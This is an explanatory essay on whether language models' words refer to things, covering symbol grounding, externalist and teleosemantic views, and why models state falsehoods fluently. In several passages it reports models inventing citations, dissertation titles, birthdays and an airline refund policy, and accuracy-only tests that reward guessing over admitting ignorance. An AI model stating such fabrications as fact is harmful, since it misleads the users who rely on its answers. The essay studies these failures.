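# Language models and words without fixed reference: incoherent answers, ambiguity and fabricated citations

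## What is missing when a language model uses a word?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models, and people use them to read contracts, summarise research and find sources. The models write fluently about almost anything, but they may read a word in its everyday sense where a document gives it a special one, or cite a court case that does not exist. One suspected cause of such mistakes, an idea older than the models, is that a system that learns words only from other words may lack any link between a word and what it stands for. Philosophers call that link reference, and they call what the word stands for its referent.

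A word's local definition is the special meaning that one document or community gives it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an attachment, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If a third party starts trading under a name that is confusingly close to a listed one but is not on the list, this contract does not require the distributor to report it. The paper's test model got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause, which does not show that "Trademarks" has such a narrow meaning, and got it right once it had the definition.

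### How a model learns a word

Developers train a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. Most of how a model handles words comes from pretraining, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the steps. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with very many dimensions. It uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that govern its calculations) to make that token slightly more probable in that context. Training repeats these steps over hundreds of billions of words or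 more.

In symbols, the model gives a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ the probability

p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

and training lowers the penalty −log p for each token that really occurred. Suppose the text runs "unauthorized use of the" and the next token is "Trademarks". If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6 (in natural logarithms). If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The calculation has no term for Exhibit A. It would come out the same if the exhibit were blank, or if the whole contract were a law school exercise. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the general point, no statement in the training text carries a label of true or false, and the model gets only examples of fluent language.

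A model still learns a great deal about words by predicting text. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get nearby vectors, so the vector for "trademark" should be close to those for "brand" and "logo". Linguists proposed in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. The model also recomputes its vectors based on the surrounding text, so "tank" has a different vector in a discussion of online games, where it means a player who absorbs hits for the group, than in a war report. A model can therefore often resolve ordinary ambiguity, provided the context contains the clue.

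Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers often hope to reduce false answers at this stage. The judges know what the words stand for, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the judges' feedback helps to connect a model to the world. But the procedure works by changing the same parameters as before, and it adds no table that pairs words with things.

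### What ties a word down

People can establish what "Trademarks" refers to in several ways. The contract defines the term by listing the names in Exhibit A. A trademark office keeps a database in which each registration number leads to a particular mark and its owner. A worker in the distributor's warehouse knows the marks from seeing them on the crates every day for years. The definition and the database record are explicit references, meaning stored links that anybody can check. The worker's link comes from personal experience and shows in an ability to pick out the right crate.

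Someone can have one of these ties and lack another, which matters for any claim that a model fails because it "lacks reference". A lawyer who has never seen the goods can answer the reporting question perfectly from Exhibit A, because the answer depends only on the definition. The warehouse worker, who knows every mark by sight, could easily get it wrong, because looking at crates doesn't show which names the parties chose to list.

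Older AI programs had explicit ties by design. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, took English commands about a virtual world of blocks, and its code linked words like "red" and "block" directly to features of the virtual objects. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a hand-built store of medical facts and rules. A model that learns only from text starts with neither kind of link, and it has never seen a crate. For "Trademarks" it has a vector shaped by countless uses of the word, most of them in other documents with other lists. It may well learn that contracts define their capitalised terms somewhere, which would let it predict that there is a list but not which names are on it. The model can apply a definition that appears in text the user supplies, but in that case the document provides the tie.

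Text-trained models answer many factual questions correctly, and some researchers have compared them to knowledge bases for that reason. But the two fail differently. A catalogue search for a book that does not exist returns nothing, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens whatever the question, so it can produce a title whether or not it has learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and none had the right title or year. Each could have replied "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but for the model that reply is another string of tokens competing with all the plausible titles.

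### The symbol grounding problem

The classic statement of the worry is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad criticized the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. He described a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or states of a computer, combined by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can read meanings into the tokens, but Harnad objected that those meanings are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like those of the words in a book. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

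Harnad's illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one unknown string of characters and find more unknown strings, and could keep going in circles without learning what any of them means. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and a life's experience. He thought learning a first language from the dictionary alone was impossible, and closer to the position of a purely symbolic program.

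*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) formalizes some of this by treating a dictionary as a network in which words point to the words they help define. Because the network contains loops, a learner who starts with no words cannot learn all of them from definitions. A learner who already knows the right starter set can learn every other word by definition alone, so only that set has to come from outside the dictionary. Harnad proposed the senses as the outside source. People can tell horses apart and can also identify an animal as a horse rather than a donkey. Harnad suggested that learned detectors for the features common to horses connect the name to the animals. Further words could then be defined from such names in descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

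Less of this carries over to language models than quotations of the dictionary example suggest. Harnad did not count neural networks, which include today's models, as symbol systems, and he saw them as a promising way to build his feature detectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a network trained only on text faces a parallel difficulty, the "vector grounding problem", because it relates numbers only to other numbers, just as older programs related symbols only to other symbols. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) similarly argues that patterns of use can show that two words have similar meanings without showing what those meanings are. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words refer to anything despite this, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the words of some models do.

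A second gap in the argument, more relevant to errors, is that the symbol grounding problem alone does not predict that an ungrounded system will misread a contract or invent a dissertation. Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and sends out replies that a native speaker could not tell from another native speaker's. By stipulation, the man makes no mistakes. The problem concerns whether the symbols mean anything to the system, and a system could give flawless answers even if they don't. Anyone who blames a model's mistakes on missing grounding also needs to explain why the lack would affect behaviour, and to support that explanation with experiments.

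### Five things called grounding

It doesn't help that "grounding" has become a name for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five, and the contract can illustrate each of them:

- Referential grounding connects a word to the thing in the world that it stands for, as "Trademarks" connects to the manufacturer's actual marks.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to traces of perception and action, such as the remembered look of a logo.
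- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, as "trademark" connects to "brand" and "infringement".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two parties do to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance by agreeing that the list in Exhibit A is complete.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to information in a knowledge base, such as an entry in a trademark register.

Pretraining on text supplies plenty of relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard referential grounding as the kind at stake in the philosophical problem, because sensorimotor links only tie one internal representation to another. For a contract reader, communicative grounding looks at least as important. Wu and Xiao point out that writers leave out whatever they assume their readers share with them. The drafter of the reporting clause wrote for someone who had already read the definitions. A model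 shares mostly general usage with that drafter, and general usage gives the wrong answer. This gap differs from the one described in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which calls text ungrounded because many word meanings come from experience of the world. Giving the model a camera would not help the distributor.

### Hallucination, and what needs explaining

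Researchers usually call a model's false statements "hallucinations", a word whose meaning has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces these changes. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In automatic summarization, it meant anything the original article did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. OpenAI uses it in this last sense, defining hallucinations as plausible but false statements. A working definition that covers these uses is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources.

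Liu and colleagues show that whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every study state what it takes as true, what part of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by the stated standard. Claims that the standard leaves undecided do not count, so this definition is narrower than the one the summary researchers used.

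The Trademarks answer, "Yes, report the similar name", fits both the clause the model saw and the ordinary meaning of the word. It is wrong only under the full contract. A test that checks answers against the supplied passage would accept it, so Wu and Xiao put missing local definitions in a separate category.

Language models misread words that are ambiguous or have a local definition, use the same concept inconsistently across tasks or wordings, and fabricate citations to works or court cases that do not exist as described. Missing reference is one possible cause of these failures, but researchers dispute it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains confident falsehoods without it. On this account, next-word prediction creates pressure towards errors on facts that the training text rarely repeats, and the usual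 tests then reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. The two explanations are hard to separate because giving a model the right definition or record should help under either one. A clearer test would be to penalise a model for wrong answers without giving it any new link between its words and things. If it then fabricates less, missing reference cannot be the whole explanation.

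## Do a language model's words refer to things in the world?

Blaming a language model's errors on missing reference assumes that its words do not refer to things in the world, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think a chatbot's sentences have no more meaning than marks that ants happen to leave in sand. Others think that "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, just as it would in a student's essay. The two camps agree on most of the engineering but disagree about what it takes for a word to refer, and so about whether the words of a system that has only processed text could do so.

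### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument against the models comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 separated linguistic form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as ink marks, pixels or bytes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
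2. Training on text supplies only the form.
3. Form alone does not reveal what it is related to.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller supported this with a thought experiment, which *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) retells and extends. Two people alone on separate islands talk over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has no access to anything the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. Then a bear attacks that islander, who begs for advice on fending it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would now give itself away, because it had never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

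Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus could not give useful advice in a bear attack is the part of their argument that matters most for explaining errors, and it has not held up well. Gubelmann adds a second pair of islanders, world-class bear fighters who talk only about fighting bears. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could pass on excellent advice without any contact with sticks. In the original story, it failed because it had no text about bears. Sahlgren and Carlsson pointed out in 2021 that most humans know what a stick is but would be useless advisers in a bear attack. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that chatbots often answer such questions plausibly.

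A defender of the argument could limit it to situations nobody has written about, since Gubelmann's octopus can only help because someone else has already fought a bear and written about it. How models cope with new situations is a fair question, but a failure there would not specifically show that their words lack reference, because people who have handled plenty of sticks can also be helpless in new situations.

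Coelho Mollo and Millière drop the prediction. In their version, the islanders may never notice the switch, and the example relies only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing in themselves. That may be a good intuition about meaning, but, as with the Chinese Room, there are no mistakes for it to explain.

### How a name reaches its bearer

Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn meaning from text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) take up the separate question of whether the words it produces refer to anything. They imagine that some ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result, but the ants have not said anything.

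Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the difference between Luke's word and the marks in the sand lies in the word's history. Luke got the name from people who had got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself, and no such chain leads to the marks in the sand. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he had never heard of Peano until he read one short, mistaken article, and the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Experience can't explain it either, since he has never met either man. The view that something outside the speaker's head fixes reference is called externalism, and its classic defenders are Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

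Putnam's own examples cover more than names. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even for a speaker who can't recognise one. This is partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, speakers on both have matching beliefs about what they drink, yet each community's word "water" refers to the liquid on its own planet.

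On this account, a word refers to whatever its history in a community of speakers connects it to, regardless of what the individual speaker knows or has seen. A language model is trained on words with such histories, so it never receives form alone. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer to the same things as the community's words.

Whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they cannot settle that. In favour of membership, models converse in apparently ordinary ways and can learn the inferences that speakers are expected to make, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". These are connections between words, which language models are best placed to learn. The main doubt is about intention, because a speaker who picks up a name may at least have to intend to use it as others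 do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, but they leave open whether a model has even that much.

They finish with Izzy, a man isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well, and when he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would presumably say that he has referred to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It gives less support to the claim that a model belongs to the community, since readers may be willing to count Izzy as a speaker just because he is a person who wants things (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!").

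### Can words mean anything if nobody means them?

The doubt about intention is the whole basis of the argument that Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put forward:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. So their outputs are meaningless.

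The argument that a speaker's intentions fix the meaning of her words starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a bat for hitting balls, and they naturally assume she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. Even within English, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. Something has to settle which conventions are in force, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can do so.

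These attitudes need not be conscious. An implicit intention is enough, meaning an inner concept (here, of the animal) that explains why the speaker said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that Kripke required an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark got the name through an unbroken chain from the emperor, but does not refer to the emperor when using it for the aardvark.

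Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model couldn't have implicit intentions. Tokenization cuts text into frequent strings of characters that need not match units of meaning. The same kind of network can process protein data or brain scans, so nothing in its design marks its numbers as language. From start to finish, training rewards the prediction of tokens. And the letters of "bat" receive the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside the model determines which meaning the word has.

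The claim about vectors is the weakest of these. It holds only for a word's starting vector, before the model recomputes it from the context. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, by Coenen and colleagues, who found that the recomputed vectors of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, an internal state specific to the animal sense has probably helped to produce the word. Such a state comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention, which they define as an inner concept that explains the choice of words. This counts against their claim that there is no fact about what "bat" means in such an answer.

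Separate clusters show that the model distinguishes two uses of a word, but they don't show that either use is about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye strengthen this objection by imagining a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on texts in that language would end up with the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They use the example against Lederman and Mahowald, who proposed that a model's outputs have derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy of a book does, because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The example is less of a problem for externalists, who allow that words can refer to different things even when whatever produces them is the same inside. The speakers on the two planets, for instance, produce the same sentences but refer to different liquids.

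Names shared by many people are harder to explain. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that if training history alone fixed the reference, a chatbot telling one of them his credit score might be talking about the famous boxer. The conversation seems to determine that the name refers to the customer, so what a model's words refer to must depend on more than the history of its training text.

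### A function acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a different way of filling the gap between a cluster of vectors and a state that is about something. They borrow it from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what an internal state represents by the function it has. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is what kept past animals with hearts alive. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it. A cell that fires when no edge is present is malfunctioning, and so it misrepresents the scene. On this approach, a model's internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

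- It stands in a suitable causal relation to that thing and carries information about it, however indirectly.
- A history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

Text-only training can satisfy the causal condition fairly easily, because people who live in the world write the text, and the world affects what they write. Direct contact isn't necessary, since most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

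The condition about selection is much harder to meet, because next-token prediction rewards the right token whether or not the resulting statement is true. To argue that models can meet it, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. If the human judges at that stage always prefer the more accurate answer, training will preserve internal states that help produce true answers because those states carry information about the facts. Success then depends on the facts, so the states acquire a function that concerns the world and not only language.

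They make a more tentative case for pretraining. There are vastly more possible descriptions of situations than situations. A model that keeps track of the situation can therefore predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences, and training should favour states that track it. They expect this only in limited domains.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate, since simple organisms have meaningful internal states and a complex system might produce impressive text without any. This answer seems fair, but a more serious difficulty is that judges can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If they have no time to look up a citation, training may favour states that produce convincing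 citations over states that track real papers. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where post-training stressed factual accuracy, so it applies least to obscure details that nobody checked.

Other critics think the theory's conditions are too easy to meet. When its authors summarised it on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that only referential grounding matters here but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

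The theory also has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to match those of a trained chatbot, the two models would assign the same probabilities to every possible next word. Yet only the chatbot's words would refer, because the other model was never trained. On this theory, then, removing reference need not change any output. Missing reference and frequent error might still go together, since the training that gives a state its function also tends to make it more accurate, but poor training would then be the cause of both.

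### What researchers have found inside models

Whether models contain states that track things outside the text is partly an empirical question. The cleanest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, the network developed internal states that encode which squares belong to the current player, which belong to the opponent and which are empty. Nanda and colleagues then altered those states, for example by changing a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the network uses the encoding to choose its predictions.

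However, Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a full list of moves determines the position of every disc. The texts written about Paris don't determine every fact about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves treat games as a special class, with fixed rules and a fixed set of objects.

They also mention a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model a few examples that paired colour words with numerical coordinates, then tested whether it could pick up the mapping. For example, "cyan" should go with a point that mixes green and blue. The right answer depends on the colour and not just on which words go together, so the task is about the world. But charts that list colour names beside their coordinates are text too, and a model could have learned a good deal from them.

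Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, draws on further findings from language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT has "knowledge neurons", which become more active when the model expresses a particular fact, and they explored editing these neurons to update or erase facts. Rhee stresses that a fact such as Paris being the capital of France can be put in many ways, so a state the model uses for all of them is more than the memory of one phrase.

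These results make it hard to maintain that models only manipulate forms without meaning, but they do not show that the models' words refer to things in the world. The bridge feature shows that the model has combined three words into a unit that affects what it writes. A feature for Sherlock Holmes could presumably arise in the same way, as could one for a non-existent paper that many authors had cited by mistake. A researcher would have to look outside the model to find out whether there was anything for the feature to refer to.

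The experiments also leave part of the teleosemantic theory untested. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it because of that contribution. They audited a simple agent in a grid world and, as a pilot, a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributes now, but they could not certify why training had kept it. Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT similarly tests what the state does now. Coelho Mollo and Millière also need a claim about why training kept that state, which is difficult to verify even in a toy system.

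### Is it a yes-or-no question?

Gubelmann thinks the dispute is mistaken because the grounding problem does not arise for language models. Harnad raised the problem against a theory of thought, and it applies to ordinary words only if they get their meaning by being mapped onto things. Gubelmann instead holds that words have meaning because a community follows norms for using them, which is why someone can make a claim with "this is a dog" but not with "tkr br drkg". Speakers who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns. He also argues that a model has no inner symbols that need grounding, because it is a statistical network and not a symbolic program.

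Gubelmann saw no reason to credit models with an inner symbolic language, partly because they were poor at systematic reasoning, such as drawing valid deductions. They have since become far better at it, which weakens this part of the case, and he allowed that new evidence for such a language would reopen the question. Inferring a norm is also different from being bound by it. A person who misuses "dog" can be corrected, and others can hold her to what she said. It is not obvious that a model that reproduces the resulting patterns is answerable in the same sense.

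Gubelmann's picture fits one of these errors rather well. The definition of "Trademarks" in Wu and Xiao's contract is a norm for using the word that is binding within that document, and the test model made its error when it did not have access to the definition.

Rhee keeps the question of reference but objects to the metaphor of a word "hooking onto" an object. The word "Paris" may come up in connection with the French government, the Louvre or the attacks of 2015, and sometimes it means a city in Texas. A "referential profile" keeps speakers on the same topic. It is an organised set of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections, and any one conversation uses only part of it. Human profiles also draw on perception and memory. A model can inherit only the traces that perception and memory leave in text, so whatever reference it has is derivative. It might therefore have much of what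 goes into referring to Paris but not all of it, which a yes-or-no answer would obscure.

Rhee also suggests that many hallucinations occur when a model activates the wrong profile or recombines parts of several. This is plausible for mix-ups between namesakes, and perhaps for citations stitched together from real papers, but Rhee reports no experiment that shows a model activating the wrong profile. If he is right, these errors happen because the model selects badly from plenty of referential structure, not because it has none.

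Quigley and Maynard call a set of test results a "profile". To produce one, an auditor first declares a standard of correct meaning, then separately measures how well a system interprets individual symbols, how well it interprets combinations and how much small disturbances disrupt it. The auditor also records where the system's mechanisms came from. Quigley and Maynard's grid-world agent interpreted single symbols accurately but failed on a combination withheld from its training, though it would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations by the declared rule. Asking whether the agent is grounded would miss this fault in how it combines symbols, which is the one thing an engineer could fix. All the results depend on the chosen standard, so a system might pass when the standard is reference to objects and fail when it is inference or social use.

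### Referring and being right

Luke's text message was false because "Peano" referred to Peano. If the word had referred to Gödel, the message would have been true, and if it had referred to nobody, Luke would not have made a mistake about anyone. This kind of error is possible partly because words refer, so reference can hardly prevent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model can have grounded states and still sometimes hallucinate, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact and fail at it. The opposite view, held by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, explains hallucination no better. If they are right, a chatbot's correct answers are as meaningless as its fabrications, so meaninglessness cannot explain the difference between them.

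The same goes for the three wrong titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation. An externalist can say that "Adam Kalai" referred to Kalai in each answer, which is why the answers were mistakes about him. The titles did not refer in the same way, since he had written no dissertation under any of them. To answer correctly, the chatbots needed to have learned the dissertation's actual title, which a firmer link between the name and the man would not have supplied.

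## Why would a system trained on text state falsehoods fluently?

Someone who blames missing grounding can accept that "Adam Kalai" may refer to Kalai when a chatbot writes it. They can still argue that a system trained only on text can check a sentence only against other text, so it may produce whatever sounds right. The rival, statistical explanation is that models state falsehoods because some facts follow no pattern and tests reward guessing. Both explanations predict fluent falsehoods, but they differ over which falsehoods to expect and what would reduce them.

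### Claims that go beyond the library

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, work out a version of the grounding explanation in unusual detail. They trace two routes from a person with a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the model route, the person writes a prompt, the model returns a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. Call the claims at the end of the human route P_human and those at the end of the model route P_AI. The model's answer is sound if

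P_AI ⊆ P_human,

which means that a well-informed person could have drawn every claim in the answer from reliable content. A hallucination is a claim in P_AI that is not in P_human, and Floridi and colleagues call it a failure of entailment.

In their example, Alice asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis. Reliable texts give light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is a sound answer, though incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination because of the soil. A refusal adds no claims, so it is always sound. For an ambiguous prompt, the safe answer contains only what holds on every reading. The definition also counts some true statements as hallucinations. If a customer asks the support chatbot of the payments company Klarna about Python programming, even a correct answer counts as a hallucination, because Klarna's customer-service material doesn't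 cover programming. The definition puts that answer in the same class as the output of Air Canada's chatbot, which described a bereavement refund policy that the airline did not have.

Floridi and colleagues consider such failures "intrinsic to this architecture, not mere implementation bugs". People who write "snow is white" have usually seen snow, and others can ask them to justify what they write. A model lacks both of these connections to the facts and learns from patterns in what such people write. It therefore gets around the symbol grounding problem by relying on writers who have already solved it. This works where the patterns in the text match the facts. Where they don't, the model has no independent access to Paris that would let it reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin".

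However, experience plays no part in Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination. Their diagram shows it as an arrow from people straight to the world, but P_human contains what a person gets by reading. Somebody in Buenos Aires who has never seen the Eiffel Tower can use an encyclopaedia to place it in Paris, without drawing on any experience of the city. They also list six places where the model's route can go wrong, and a system with eyes and hands could go wrong at any of them: the cutting of text into tokens, the choice of training data, the training itself, the prompt, the random element in choosing tokens, and the reader's interpretation.

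The word "intrinsic" is also hard to reconcile with the rule about refusals. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate in this sense, so the argument can establish at most that a text-trained model that keeps answering will sometimes be wrong, which is also true of a librarian. Floridi and colleagues say models succeed on subjects where the training texts contain enough consistent, accurate and well-distributed examples. That condition concerns the statistics of the text and doesn't depend on the idea of grounding.

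*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) similarly argues that in a transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, tokens gain significance only from other tokens, without the "temporality, mood, and care" that stabilize human understanding. This argument does not clearly predict which errors a model will make. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong and are more likely to get Adam Kalai's wrong, yet they lack mood and care equally in both cases.

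### The missing common ground

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models hallucinate because they lack both common ground and a model of the world to determine which facts are true. Common ground is the stock of facts that speakers share and know they share. If A says "he will come", B knows that "he" is Fred because Fred is the only other person in sight. If B replies "we will set off then", A knows that "then" means when Fred arrives. Each remark adds to the stock, and both speakers keep track of the additions. In his view, language models have learned the word patterns that such conversations produce but keep no stable stock of facts, not even a shared fact such as "this is a factual discussion", so they can switch from one common ground to another in the middle of an utterance.

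A language model can lack the facts it needs even when the kind of conversation is clear. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The prompt plainly called for a factual answer, so the problem was that the model lacked the date and any tendency to admit this.

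Worden's other example is chess. He wrote in January 2026 that a language model can recite the rules but cannot finish a game without breaking them, because it does not share the fact that both players must make legal moves. He names no model and reports no games in that passage, so the example is weak evidence about any particular system. His inference is also doubtful, since Othello-GPT kept track of the board after training only on transcripts of moves.

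The remark about Fred is more convincing. A model that receives only the words "he will come" cannot find out who is in the room, and neither can a person who reads the same transcript a week later. A sentence that mentioned Fred would help both. Wu and Xiao's test model similarly lacked the definition of "Trademarks". So the common-ground account works best when a word's meaning depends on something outside the supplied text, and it adds little when the question is about somebody's date of birth.

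### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai and colleagues begin their statistical explanation with a yes-or-no task. A learner receives a large pile of statements, each with the label "valid" or "error", and then has to label new ones. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a learner can pick up. Birthdays do not, since nothing about the name Colin Merivale marks 29 August as the wrong date. Kalai and colleagues call the task "Is-It-Valid" (IIV) and prove that a model that is bad at it must also produce errors:

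err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- err is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of mistakes when the model itself serves as the judge in the Is-It-Valid task. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half the test items come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are random picks from E.
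- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above the threshold 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives them and the total that the training distribution gives them.

Suppose the judge is right nine times out of ten, so err_iiv is 0.1. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. If δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.19. At least about 19% of the model's outputs would be false, even though its training text contained no falsehoods.

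The factor of two comes from the test's even mix of valid and false texts. Suppose the judge gets a tenth of the test wrong, and all its mistakes are valid texts that it rejects because the model gives them too little probability. Since only half the test comes from the training distribution, these texts make up a fifth of that distribution. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must then also fall below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it is errors. If the judge's mistakes are instead false texts that it accepts, each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must give it more than 1/|E|, over twice as much, for the judge to accept it.

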